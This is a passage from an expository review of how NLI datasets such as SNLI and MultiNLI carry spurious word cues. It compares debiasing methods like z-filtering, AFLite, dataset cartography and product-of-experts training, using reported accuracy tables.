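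In the filtered set, "nobody" occurs three times, twice in contradictions. Its z for contradiction is 1.2, down from 2.2 in the original six examples, so filtering weakened the correlation but did not remove it.

The result depends on the order of the examples. If the filter takes them from last to first, it accepts examples 6 and 5, then 4 and 3, since no word is yet biased towards contradiction. "Nobody" then has two contradictions out of three and a z of 1.2, while "reads" and "eats" each have a z of 1.4 from a single occurrence. One of those two words takes the place on the list instead of "nobody", so the filter also accepts examples 2 and 1 and rejects nothing. In a large, shuffled dataset, order should have a much smaller effect overall, but it would still influence which examples the filter keeps.

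Batch size matters for a similar reason. With batches of four, all four contradictions would enter before the filter had calculated anything. Magomere and colleagues used z-filtering on hypotheses written by a language model. They found that using smaller batches or a larger k removed more examples and left lower z-statistics. They chose a k of 20 and batches of 200.

### Removing a cue can create another

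Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that deleting easy examples might not remove the cues. If someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. z-filtering should avoid this extreme because it stops rejecting contradictions with "no" once the word is no longer near the top of the list of biased words.

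Something similar seems to have happened in *FinNLI* anyway. Before filtering, "might" was a strong cue for neutral, with a z of 56.75. Magomere and colleagues report a z of 25.82 after filtering and describe this as a reduction, but the label listed is now contradiction. If that label is not a misprint, the filter reversed the cue. This may be because neutral hypotheses with "might" often contained other blocked words, such as "influence" or "factors", and the filter kept rejecting them for those words even after "might" had left the list.

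The same results suggest that near-duplicates can fill the list. The ten strongest features before filtering include "influence", "influenced" and "influenced by", as well as "flu" and "actors", which are odd cues in financial text. The z-statistics of "flu" and "actors" are close to those of "influence" and "factors", so the program was probably finding them inside these longer words. Each duplicate takes one of the 20 places for its label and leaves an unrelated cue unblocked.

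### How much data filtering costs

When Wu and colleagues applied z-filtering to SNLI itself, it kept about 127,000 of the 549,367 examples. It rejected an even larger share, about 85%, of the pairs from a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write SNLI-style examples, because the model had learned SNLI's cues along with its style.

The hypothesis-only BERT's guess probably accounts for most of the examples filtered out of SNLI. This feature has z-statistics between 422 and 436, compared with 68 for "nobody". If BERT guesses each label equally often, these values mean it is right about 81% of the time and wrong on about 105,000 examples. Its guesses carry no information about the label only if a third of them are right, so the filtered set could keep all the examples it gets wrong but only about 53,000 of those it gets right. This feature alone would therefore limit the set to around 160,000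 examples.

Wu and colleagues trained the generator further so that the filter would reject fewer of its examples, rewarding it for examples that pass and penalising the specific words that caused rejections. By their counts, about 808,000 of some 2 million generated pairs (40%) then passed, up from 15%. These totals exclude pairs that an earlier quality check had removed.

The rejected examples also contain things a model should learn. Gururangan and colleagues point out that a dog is an animal, so removing the pairs in which "animal" replaces "dog" could make that relationship harder to learn. They suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead of eliminating them.

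### What remains after filtering

Filtering weakens the listed correlations without removing them. In one of Wu and colleagues' debiased versions of SNLI, which combines filtered original and generated pairs, the highest z-statistics are about 17.5 for entailment, 15.3 for neutral and 17.0 for contradiction. These are far below the original values but well above 5, the approximate threshold that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI. The z-statistics of the top five features for each label are within about 0.1 of one another. This is expected from a filter that blocks only the 20 strongest features per label, because the z-statistics of weaker features can keep rising until they match those of the strongest.

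Cues that are not on the feature list can remain or get stronger. After Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI to balance single words, they checked 200 random two-word sequences. On average, the gap between a sequence's label shares and the whole dataset's had roughly doubled, from 0.059 to 0.122. Adding two-word sequences to the list would help with those, but longer combinations would remain, and nobody can list every feature of a text.

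Some cues aren't tied to particular words. *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve, tested a filter based on the PMI between words and labels. It measured how much the distributions of examples differed between the two labels, with a score of zero meaning they were identical. The PMI filter lowered the score only from 2.53 to 2.42, while a filter that uses a trained model's representations lowered it to 0.12. The bias that the PMI filter missed was in the structure of the examples, which word counts don't capture.

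### Replacing or adding examples

For *SEA-NLI*, researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a score for each word, to predict the labels of the test examples. They removed the examples it got right and generated replacements, so filtering need not shrink a dataset. This method catches examples in which many weak cues add up, which any cutoff for individual words would miss. It also removes some examples without any cue, because random guessing is right a third of the time with three equally common labels.

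Román Jaimes adds counterexamples instead. He takes SNLI examples with one of the strongest two-word cues, keeps the hypothesis, and has a language model edit the premise until a different label is correct. In the original premise of one contradiction, a dog "jumps to catch" a toy. In the edited premise, the dog "swims underwater" to catch it, which entails the same hypothesis. He accepts an edit only if two language models approve it, including the one that wrote it. Each hypothesis then appears once with each of two labels, so its length and all its words are balanced across those labels, including cues that nobody listed.

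However, NLI has three labels, and his method turns contradictions only into entailments. If each of the 1,784 examples with "nobody is" got a counterpart, half of the resulting 3,568 would be contradictions, half would be entailments and none would be neutral. The z-statistic for contradiction would fall from about 60 to 21, but a model could still use the phrase to rule out "neutral".

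## How are biased and unbiased examples separated by using trained models?

Filters that count words can only block the cues on their list. The alternative is to train a model on the dataset and see which examples it classifies easily. A model can use any cue it is able to learn, including word combinations and patterns that no researcher has noticed. But the model's success on an example doesn't show whether the example contains a spurious cue or is just clear.

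### Easy and hard test examples

The simplest method uses a hypothesis-only classifier, which doesn't see the premise. Gururangan and colleagues divided each NLI test set into easy examples, which this classifier labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it got wrong. In SNLI, 67% of the test examples are easy. They then took three neural networks that performed well at the time, trained them on both premises and hypotheses, and measured their accuracy on the easy and hard examples separately. The MultiNLI figures are for the test set from the same genres as the training data.

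| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. Gaps of 20 to 30 points fit that conclusion, but the models must also have used the premise, because they got about 70% of SNLI's hard examples right. The classifier gets every hard example wrong, so a model that used only the classifier's cues would get nearly all of them wrong too.

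The split is also rough. Suppose the classifier finds a decisive cue in some examples and guesses among the three labels in the rest. To reach 67% accuracy, it would need a cue in about half of the examples and would gain the other 17 points from lucky guesses. About a quarter of the easy examples would then contain no cue. The hard part mixes examples without a cue, examples whose cue points to the wrong label, and examples that annotators mislabelled. Mislabelled examples lower every model's score on the hard part, whether or not the model relies on the hypothesis.

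The split is more useful for comparing models. DIIN beat DAM by 1.8 points on the whole SNLI test set, but by 3.3 points on the hard examples and 1.0 on the easy ones. On MultiNLI, its lead was 8.3 points on the hard examples and 2.3 on the easy ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from examples whose labels can't be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

This method doesn't transfer directly to training data, because a classifier can memorise the examples it trains on, and then nearly all of them look easy.

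### AFLite: removing the most predictable examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, avoids this problem by scoring each example only with classifiers that did not train on it. *WinoGrande* introduced the algorithm, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on SNLI and other datasets. For SNLI, it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training data and discard that tenth. Run the model on all the other examples and save its internal representation of each one, which is a list of numbers.
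2. Train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, to predict the label from the representations of 50,000 random examples. Test it on the rest. Repeat this 64 times with new random samples.
3. Calculate each example's predictability score, which is the share of these test predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
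5. Return to step 2, and stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

Filtering starts with about 495,000 examples, so each one falls outside the training sample in about 58 of the 64 repetitions. An example that the classifiers get right 52 times out of 58 has a score of 0.90 and will probably be removed early. One that they get right 35 times has a score of 0.60 and stays for now. The scores change after each removal. For example, once most contradictions containing "nobody" have been removed, the classifiers can no longer learn that cue.

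The filter kept about 92,000 of SNLI's 550,000 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy was 92.6% on the original data and 62.6% when Le Bras and colleagues trained and tested it on the filtered data. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since training on 92,000 random examples gave 88.3% accuracy. Repeated filtering lowered accuracy more than a single pass with one model, which removed the same number of examples but left RoBERTa at 72.1%.

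Le Bras and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that spurious cues had inflated the original score. But the filter removes examples whose labels can be predicted from RoBERTa's representations, and those representations also reflect what RoBERTa has correctly learned about the sentences. RoBERTa is therefore almost certain to score low on the remaining examples.

Human accuracy is more informative, and it fell from 88.1% to 77.8% when measured against the SNLI annotators' labels. People don't get their answers from SNLI's word statistics, so the drop suggests that the filter removed many clear examples and left a higher share of doubtful ones. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples.

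The filter removed both biased examples and simple, valid ones. In one removed example, "The cat is not catching a treat" is supposed to contradict a premise about a dog catching one. The filter should remove examples like this, because "cat" and "not" are both known cues for contradiction. In another, a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand entails "A man smiles", a simple but valid inference that a model should be able to make. The filter also changed the mix of labels, leaving many more neutral examples than contradictions, and a model can exploit that imbalance too.

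AFLite kept 12,282 of about 47,000 examples in WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve. In one example it removed, a monkey loves the balls but ignores the blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can find that "them" refers to the balls by matching the positive word "exciting" with the positive word "loved". *WinoGrande* treats this pattern as a bias of the dataset, but a person might reason in much the same way, since people tend to love what they find exciting. AFLite can detect that the pattern is predictable, but not whether it is spurious.

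The result of filtering also depends on the model that supplies the representations. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on a version of SNLI that Le Bras and colleagues had filtered with an older, weaker model, 71.4% after filtering with BERT, and 62.6% after filtering with RoBERTa itself. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a fully capable model would solve every example that contains a usable signal, so filtering with it would leave only examples from which it could learn nothing. New models soon did better on WinoGrande, as they did on HellaSWAG, and the best WinoGrande score rose from 79% at its release to 90% by 2022.

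### Dataset cartography: confidence and variability

A model's predictions during training contain more information than its final answer. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned RoBERTa for several epochs, or passes through the training data. After each epoch, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each example's correct label, meaning the label in the dataset. They summarise these probabilities with two numbers:

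confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( ((p₁ − confidence)² + … + (p_E − confidence)²) / E )

Here E is the number of epochs, and p₁ to p_E are the probabilities after each epoch. Confidence is their average, and variability is their standard deviation. The table shows four invented NLI examples over four epochs.

| Example | Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability |
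|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.94, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10, 0.60, 0.90, 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.04, 0.06, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Like most of SNLI, Example A is what Swayamdipta and colleagues call easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Examples B and C are ambiguous, which here means only that the model's probability varied a lot. Example D is hard to learn, because the model consistently assigns a higher probability to another label.

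To find out which examples are most useful, they trained new models on either the third of the data with the highest variability or the third with the lowest confidence. They tested the models on SNLI's test set and on NLI Diagnostics, a set of 1,105 handwritten examples covering particular features of language.

| Training data | SNLI test set | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.0% | 61.8% |
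| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% |
| Hardest third | 91.8% | 62.0% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% |

Training on the ambiguous third of the data beat training on all of it by only 1.7 points on NLI Diagnostics. That is weak evidence by itself, since a test set of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 points and each figure is the best of three runs. But training on the ambiguous third of MultiNLI, QNLI and WinoGrande also beat training on the full datasets, by about two points each, on out-of-distribution tests.

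Removing every easy example can make training fail, even if many of those examples contain cues. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model only on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than guessing. When they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones, the model learned the task and scored higher on WinoGrande's own validation set than a model trained on a random 17% of the training data.

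### Hard examples and wrong labels

An example may be hard because its words point to the wrong label, or because the label itself is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by changing the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, chosen from the easy ones, and retraining the model. The model's confidence in those examples fell sharply. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise changed labels from confidence alone.

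A similar experiment on SNLI flagged about 15,000 training examples as probably mislabelled. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

One of SNLI's hard examples is mislabeled. The premise describes pedestrians walking down a street, and the hypothesis "The pedestrians are outside" is labeled "contradiction" when it should be "entailment". Because "outside" is a known cue for entailment, the wrong label makes this look like a valuable example in which the cue misleads. A method that keeps examples because a model fails on them would keep this one, and training on it would teach the model something false.

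The 15,000 flagged examples are less than 3% of SNLI. Even if all of them were in the hardest third, they would make up only about 8% of that third. Their share could be much higher in a smaller set of very hard examples. If AFLite kept most of the flagged examples, for instance, they would be about 15% of the filtered SNLI data, which could explain much of the drop in human accuracy.

### Forgotten examples

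Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, recorded whether the model's answer was right after each epoch instead of averaging probabilities. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. Example B in the table is forgettable because the model gets it right after the second epoch and wrong after the third. Example D is forgettable because the model never gets it right. Example C is not forgettable, despite its high variability, because the model gets it right after the second epoch and after every later one.

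They looked for forgettable examples with weak models, which depend more on simple patterns. One was a bag-of-words model, which averages the words of each sentence and ignores their order. In MultiNLI, 63,390 of the 392,703 training examples were forgettable for this model, compared with 17,748 for BERT.

Even the bag-of-words model probably missed many relevant examples because it memorised them. It must have classified at least 84% of the training examples correctly at the end of training, since the other 16% include every example it had forgotten or never learned. But it classified only 64% of new examples correctly, so it had evidently memorised many training examples that its general patterns would have got wrong, and those don't count as forgettable.

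Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MultiNLI and then again on only the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, instead of deleting the rest. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words whether or not one entails the other. It fell from 84.4% to 83.1% on MultiNLI. Extra training on the same number of random examples barely helped on HANS.

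The initial training on the full data was essential. BERT scored 49.6% on MultiNLI when fine-tuned only on the examples that were forgettable for BERT itself, compared with 74.7% when fine-tuned on a random sample of the same size. The model learned the task poorly from difficult examples alone, as also happened with the most ambiguous WinoGrande examples.

The weak model also has to rely on the bias that researchers want to counter. The bag-of-words model sees both sentences, and its forgettable examples helped against word overlap but not on the hard part of MultiNLI, which depends on cues in the hypothesis. Forgettable examples from a hypothesis-only model raised BERT's accuracy there from 76.5% to 78.0%. Researchers don't have to list the cues, but their choice of model and input still affects which cues the method finds.

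### Training on the biased part

Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* for making the training data more biased when testing a model. No filter removes every cue, and the weak cues that remain are hard to find, so it is difficult to tell whether a model has learned to ignore them. Reif and Schwartz therefore train the model only on the biased examples and test it only on the others, which they call anti-biased. To do well, the model must learn something from the biased examples besides their cues. They propose this as an additional test and do not recommend collecting biased data.

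They select anti-biased examples in three ways, using RoBERTa-base:

- **Low confidence:** the examples with the lowest confidence, as in dataset cartography.
- **Partial input:** the examples with the lowest confidence when the model sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis.
- **Minority label:** the examples whose label is in the minority among similar examples. Reif and Schwartz sort the data into ten clusters according to the model's internal representations. If most examples in a cluster are entailments, its other examples count as anti-biased.

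The biased part contains 79% to 87% of the training data, depending on the dataset. The table shows the accuracy of the larger model, RoBERTa-large, on the anti-biased test examples after training on all the data and after training on the biased part. WANLI and ANLI are NLI datasets whose creators tried to include fewer easy cues.

| Dataset | Low confidence | Partial input | Minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
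| MultiNLI | 59.9% → 51.7% | 79.7% → 68.2% | 71.9% → 50.5% |
| QQP | 59.4% → 49.0% | 78.6% → 60.3% | 73.5% → 31.3% |
| WANLI | 19.7% → 13.7% | 59.5% → 43.5% | 60.2% → 25.8% |
| ANLI | 14.8% → 5.8% | 34.9% → 16.0% | 44.3% → 12.3% |

The smaller amount of training data hardly matters, since training on a random sample of the same size gave nearly the same results as training on the full dataset. The models still learned the tasks. On the ordinary MultiNLI test, accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.4%.

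On QQP, which has two labels, 31.3% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must be using something that the examples in a cluster share and that points to the wrong label in the minority examples. In a separate check, accuracy on the HANS pairs without entailment fell from 56.5% to 2.9% after training on the biased part of MultiNLI. The minority examples that Reif and Schwartz had removed from the training data evidently included many that train a model not to rely on word overlap.

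The low-confidence scores are harder to interpret. Even after training on all of ANLI, RoBERTa-large got only 14.8% of those test examples right, far below the third expected from guessing. This is partly because Reif and Schwartz chose examples that a smaller version of the same model had failed on. Mislabelled examples also tend to have low confidence, and a good model should predict a different label for them. The minority-label method can also select mislabelled examples, since their labels are likely to differ from those of their neighbours. Reif and Schwartz also tuned the clustering on a separate sentiment dataset to produce the largest drop, so the size of the drops partly reflects that tuning.

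Adding back 20% of the minority examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but further additions helped much less. Two common remedies barely helped when the training data contained no minority examples. Lowering the weight of biased examples raised accuracy on MultiNLI's minority examples from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training on only the most ambiguous third of the biased part raised it to 51.4%. Both remedies increase the influence of helpful examples, but few were left.

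### Do models and word counts find the same examples?

Selecting examples by how a model learns them weakens word-label correlations. Gardner and colleagues calculated z-statistics for the words in SNLI's ambiguous examples, after balancing the labels, and in a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words passed the threshold in the ambiguous examples, including both common words with weak correlations and words with strong ones, like "nobody". They published this comparison as plots without counts, so the size of the difference is hard to state. The difference makes sense because a model should quickly learn an example whose words point to the right label, and the example's variability will then be low.

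Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues counted six words, including "not", "no" and "never", in MultiNLI hypotheses. At least one of them appears in 31.5% of all contradictions and 10.4% of other examples. Among the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so the correlation between these words and contradiction almost disappears and slightly reverses.

AFLite weakened word cues but did not eliminate them. A classifier that uses only the PMI between words and labels scored 54.5% on SNLI and 41.9% on the filtered version. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the surplus of neutral examples.

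These checks compare word frequencies in whole subsets, so they don't show that the two approaches select the same examples. In some cases they must disagree. Du and colleagues' 80% rule marks every example with "nobody" as biased, including the 13 in SNLI that are not contradictions. Those 13 should be difficult for a model that has learned the cue, so a model-based method would probably keep them. z-filtering is closer to the model-based methods here, because it blocks an example only if the cue matches the example's label.

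They also remove very different amounts of data. The 80% rule marks less than 5% of SNLI as biased, while AFLite removed about 80% of the examples it scored, so at least three quarters of the scored examples were unbiased under the rule but predictable to the classifiers. Some of these probably contain weaker cues or combinations of cues, while others may be easy because the meaning of the sentences makes the label clear. For instance, RoBERTa easily learned an example that pairs a premise about a girl examining a rock with the hypothesis "Two men writing a draft of a speech." The hypothesis has no well-known cue word for contradiction, but the two sentences plainly describe different scenes.

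## Do models trained on debiased data do better where the words mislead?

Filtering, reweighting, generating and editing examples can all weaken the cues in a training set, but this is only useful if it leads to a better model. Researchers therefore train one model on the original data and another on the debiased data, then compare their accuracy on tests where the cue points to the wrong label. They also compare accuracy on the in-distribution test, where giving up a cue usually lowers accuracy.

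### What the tests measure

SNLI-hard is the third of SNLI's test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Most of that classifier's success comes from single words, so SNLI-hard tests fairly directly whether a model relies on word cues. MultiNLI has hard test sets of the same kind.

HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, rather than on single words. In its pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and half of the pairs are entailments. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment gets that half right and the other half wrong. For instance, "The senators were helped by the managers" contains every word of "The senators helped the managers" but does not entail it. The label can't be inferred from any single word, so a higher HANS score is not direct evidence that a model relies less on words like "nobody".

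HANS may also exaggerate how much models rely on overlap. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI. It correctly classified only 56.2% of HANS's non-entailment pairs, but 93.6% of the MultiNLI non-entailment pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%, respectively. Both models got at least 96% of the entailment pairs right in both sets.

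Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to grammar. HANS requires a model to understand passives and words like "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so a model may fail because it never learned them. The MultiNLI pairs could also be too easy. When a hypothesis repeats most of its premise but doesn't follow from it, the reason may be an added "not", which is itself a cue. The true extent of the problem probably lies between the two results.

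### Generated and filtered data

z-filtering removes most of SNLI's training pairs, so Wu and colleagues generated more. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis to match. The hypotheses often didn't fit their labels, so they also showed the model real pairs with a wrong label attached and trained it to give those hypotheses a low probability. After training it further to avoid biased features, they sampled five million pairs. A RoBERTa-large model trained on SNLI then checked each pair, and they kept a pair only if RoBERTa gave the intended label a probability above 95%. The pairs that passed went on to z-filtering.

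BERT-base trained on filtered SNLI plus the filtered new pairs (927,906 examples in all) reached 82.82% accuracy on SNLI-hard, up from 80.34% when trained on the original SNLI. Its accuracy on the whole SNLI test set fell from 90.45% to 88.08%.

Since SNLI-hard is about a third of the test set, these figures imply that accuracy on the easy two thirds fell from about 95% to 91%. The model gained roughly 80 correct answers on the hard examples and lost more than 300 on the easy ones. It seems to rely less on the cues without having become good enough at comparing the sentences to make up for the loss.

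The debiased set is also 69% larger than SNLI, so some of the gain on SNLI-hard could come from the extra data. Wu and colleagues checked this by training BERT-base on several other combinations of data. In the table, "filtered" means z-filtered, and all the generated pairs had passed RoBERTa's check.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.45% | 80.34% |
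| Filtered SNLI | 127,000 | 84.93% | 80.52% |
| Generated pairs, unfiltered | 549,000 | 88.59% | 80.41% |
| Original SNLI and unfiltered generated pairs | 1,142,000 | 90.72% | 81.45% |
| Original SNLI and filtered generated pairs | 1,142,000 | 90.67% | 81.78% |
| Filtered SNLI and filtered generated pairs, cut to SNLI's size | 549,000 | 87.59% | 82.35% |
| Filtered SNLI and filtered generated pairs, all | 928,000 | 88.08% | 82.82% |

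Extra data explains little of the gain, since about four fifths of the gain remained when the debiased set was cut to SNLI's original size. Filtering SNLI without adding data did not help, but it kept accuracy on SNLI-hard steady with less than a quarter of the data. The ablations don't include training on 127,000 random SNLI pairs, which would show how much filtering made up for the lost data.

Filtering the added pairs matters much less if the original SNLI stays in the training set, which is unsurprising because the original pairs still contain all their cues. Filtering raised SNLI-hard accuracy from 81.45% to 81.78%, while repeated runs of either version typically differed by about half a point. Keeping the original SNLI avoided any loss of in-distribution accuracy but roughly halved the gain on the hard examples.

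The gain may also come from using RoBERTa-large to check the generated pairs. RoBERTa-large is a stronger model than BERT-base, and its selection of pairs may have transferred some of its ability to BERT-base. The check mattered, since BERT-base scored only 76.05% on SNLI-hard when trained on 549,000 unchecked generated pairs. But help from a stronger model can't explain why the debiased data also raised RoBERTa-large's own accuracy on SNLI-hard, from 83.61% to 85.09%.

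The best results on MultiNLI came when Wu and colleagues kept all the original pairs and added filtered ones. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 75.88% to 78.60% on the hard test set from the same genres as the training data, and from 84.11% to 85.12% on the corresponding ordinary test set. However, the added pairs nearly doubled the training data, and Wu and colleagues report no size-matched comparison for MultiNLI.

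The improvement was uneven across other tests. Accuracy on HANS rose from 54.4% to 67.7% when both the original and the generated MultiNLI pairs were filtered, which makes sense because word overlap is one of the features the filter blocks. Average accuracy across seven kinds of test, including HANS, rose by 4.2 points, and HANS alone accounts for nearly half of that. Accuracy barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.3%, on tests that add negations, repeated words, irrelevant text or spelling errors.

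Stronger models gained less from debiased data. Across five tests, it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base, 1.2 for RoBERTa-large and 1.1 for ALBERT-xxlarge. Choosing a better model made a bigger difference than debiasing. RoBERTa-large scored about 85% on MultiNLI's hard examples after training on the original data, while BERT-base scored about 79% after training on debiased data.

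### Lower weights for biased examples

Less-Learn-Shortcut, the method that gives biased examples less weight during training, has smaller effects. Du and colleagues trained three models on LCQMC and tested them on DuQM, the adversarial set derived from search queries. They also trained the models on SNLI and tested them on HANS. The table compares their method with ordinary training and with extra training on the examples the model had forgotten.

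| Model | Training | LCQMC | DuQM | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 87.16% | 67.99% | 90.80% | 57.71% |
| BERT | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 87.86% | 69.20% | 90.82% | 59.33% |
| BERT | Forgotten examples | 86.84% | 68.20% | 90.48% | 61.51% |
| ERNIE | Ordinary | 87.63% | 70.08% | 91.19% | 62.59% |
| ERNIE | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 88.16% | 71.65% | 91.12% | 64.76% |
| ERNIE | Forgotten examples | 87.04% | 71.62% | 90.91% | 65.22% |
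| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.58% | 72.86% | 92.54% | 74.31% |
| RoBERTa | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 88.46% | 74.18% | 92.42% | 74.88% |
| RoBERTa | Forgotten examples | 86.50% | 73.76% | 92.25% | 74.65% |

Less-Learn-Shortcut raised scores by 1.2 to 1.6 points on DuQM and 0.6 to 2.2 points on HANS, with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy. Extra training on forgotten examples helped BERT and ERNIE more than Less-Learn-Shortcut did on HANS, but it lowered accuracy on both in-distribution tests. Du and colleagues attribute the extra training's success on HANS to the number of examples that smaller models forget. BERT forgot about 56,000 SNLI examples, and RoBERTa forgot about 37,000.

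Less-Learn-Shortcut also raised accuracy on LCQMC's own test set, which is surprising because the biased words should still help there. A likely reason is that many of LCQMC's biased words are rare and reached the 80% threshold by chance. Their skews would not carry over to the test set, so a model that relies less on them would make fewer mistakes. If so, part of the benefit comes from less overfitting and has little to do with cues that hold across the dataset.

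The gains on DuQM are also hard to interpret because 72% of its pairs don't match. A program that always answered "no match" would beat BERT and ERNIE under every method in the table. Any change that made a model choose "no match" more often could raise its score, even if the model relied on particular words as much as before. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would help rule this out. On the questions from the phone maker's app, where the pairs are not adversarial, Less-Learn-Shortcut made almost no difference. BERT's accuracy went from 81.99% to 81.84% and RoBERTa's from 82.60% to 82.81%.

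When Du and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with their debiasing method, its accuracy on HANS rose only from 52.01% to 52.24%. Their 80% rule marks so few MultiNLI examples as biased that the method left nearly all the examples' weights unchanged. They conclude that the method doesn't suit relatively unbiased datasets. But Wu and colleagues improved accuracy on MultiNLI's hard examples by nearly three points, so the problem is more likely that the 80% rule misses weaker cues.

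### Product-of-experts training

Some methods leave the training data alone and change how the model learns from it. In product-of-experts training, researchers pair the main model with a bias-only model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. For each label, they multiply the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

combined(label) = p(label) × b(label) / Σ p × b

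Here p is the main model's probability, b is the bias-only model's, and the sum runs over all labels. The training loss depends on the combined prediction, but only the main model is used at test time.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other labels 5% each. The main model gives each label a third, so the combined probabilities are also 90%, 5% and 5%. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to the difference between 1 and that label's combined probability. If the correct label is contradiction, the difference is 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, so the main model learns little from the example. If the correct label is entailment, the difference is 0.95, so the main model learns more than usual.

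Product-of-experts training increases the influence of the rare examples in which the word "nobody" suggests the wrong label. Less-Learn-Shortcut lowers the weight of every example that contains a biased word, including these rare ones.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) gives a justification from probability theory. Assume that, once the label is known, the cue and the rest of the example are independent. The probability of a label given the whole example is then proportional to

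p(label | rest) × p(label | cue) / p(label)

If the labels are equally common, the last term makes no difference, leaving the product of the two predictions. If the bias-only model supplies the part that depends on the cue, the main model should learn the part that depends on the rest. But the assumption is doubtful in SNLI, because someone who has to contradict a caption about a pool will probably mention the pool, so the hypothesis depends on the premise even when the label is fixed.

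Still, the method worked well when Wu and colleagues used it to train BERT-base on the original SNLI. Accuracy on SNLI-hard was 82.92%, about the same as with their debiased data, while accuracy on SNLI fell by only 0.2 points instead of 2.4. Using both the method and the debiased data gave 84.48% on SNLI-hard and 87.65% on SNLI. These results come from single runs, however, and were very sensitive to two settings that control the bias-only model's influence. Wu and colleagues tried 42 combinations and chose the best for each test separately, which may overstate the method's benefit, because someone who doesn't know in advance which cue will fail can't tune for it.

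*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that debiased training on SNLI lowered ELECTRA-Small's accuracy from 89.30% to 89.10% and its agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier from 49.85% to 45.00% of test examples. Despite the title, the method is closer to Less-Learn-Shortcut, because it divides each example's loss by the hypothesis-only classifier's confidence raised to the power 1.5, whether or not the classifier is right, instead of multiplying predictions.

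The drop in agreement is hard to interpret. Even a perfect model would agree with the classifier whenever the classifier was right, so less agreement isn't always better. Mathew gives the classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure can't be correct for the same test set, because a model with 89.1% accuracy would then have to agree with the classifier at least 46.8% of the time, which is more than the reported agreement. Some examples also reportedly received ten times the weight of others, but with three labels the formula allows a ratio of about five at most.

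The study also has no results on SNLI-hard or HANS. The closest substitute is a set of 150 SNLI examples with a negation and many shared words. Accuracy on this set was 82.7% after debiased training and 78.9% after ordinary training, a difference of about six examples that could easily be chance.

### Editing examples to change the label

Another approach is to add edited copies of the training examples. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to change film reviews from positive to negative or the reverse, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Whatever the workers leave alone, such as the film's genre, should then appear with both labels and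 stop predicting either.

The training set had 1,707 original reviews and an edited copy of each. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on 3,400 original reviews, to compare training sets of about the same size. The table shows the results for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a classifier that adds up a score for each word.

| Test set | SVM, originals only | SVM, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
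|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
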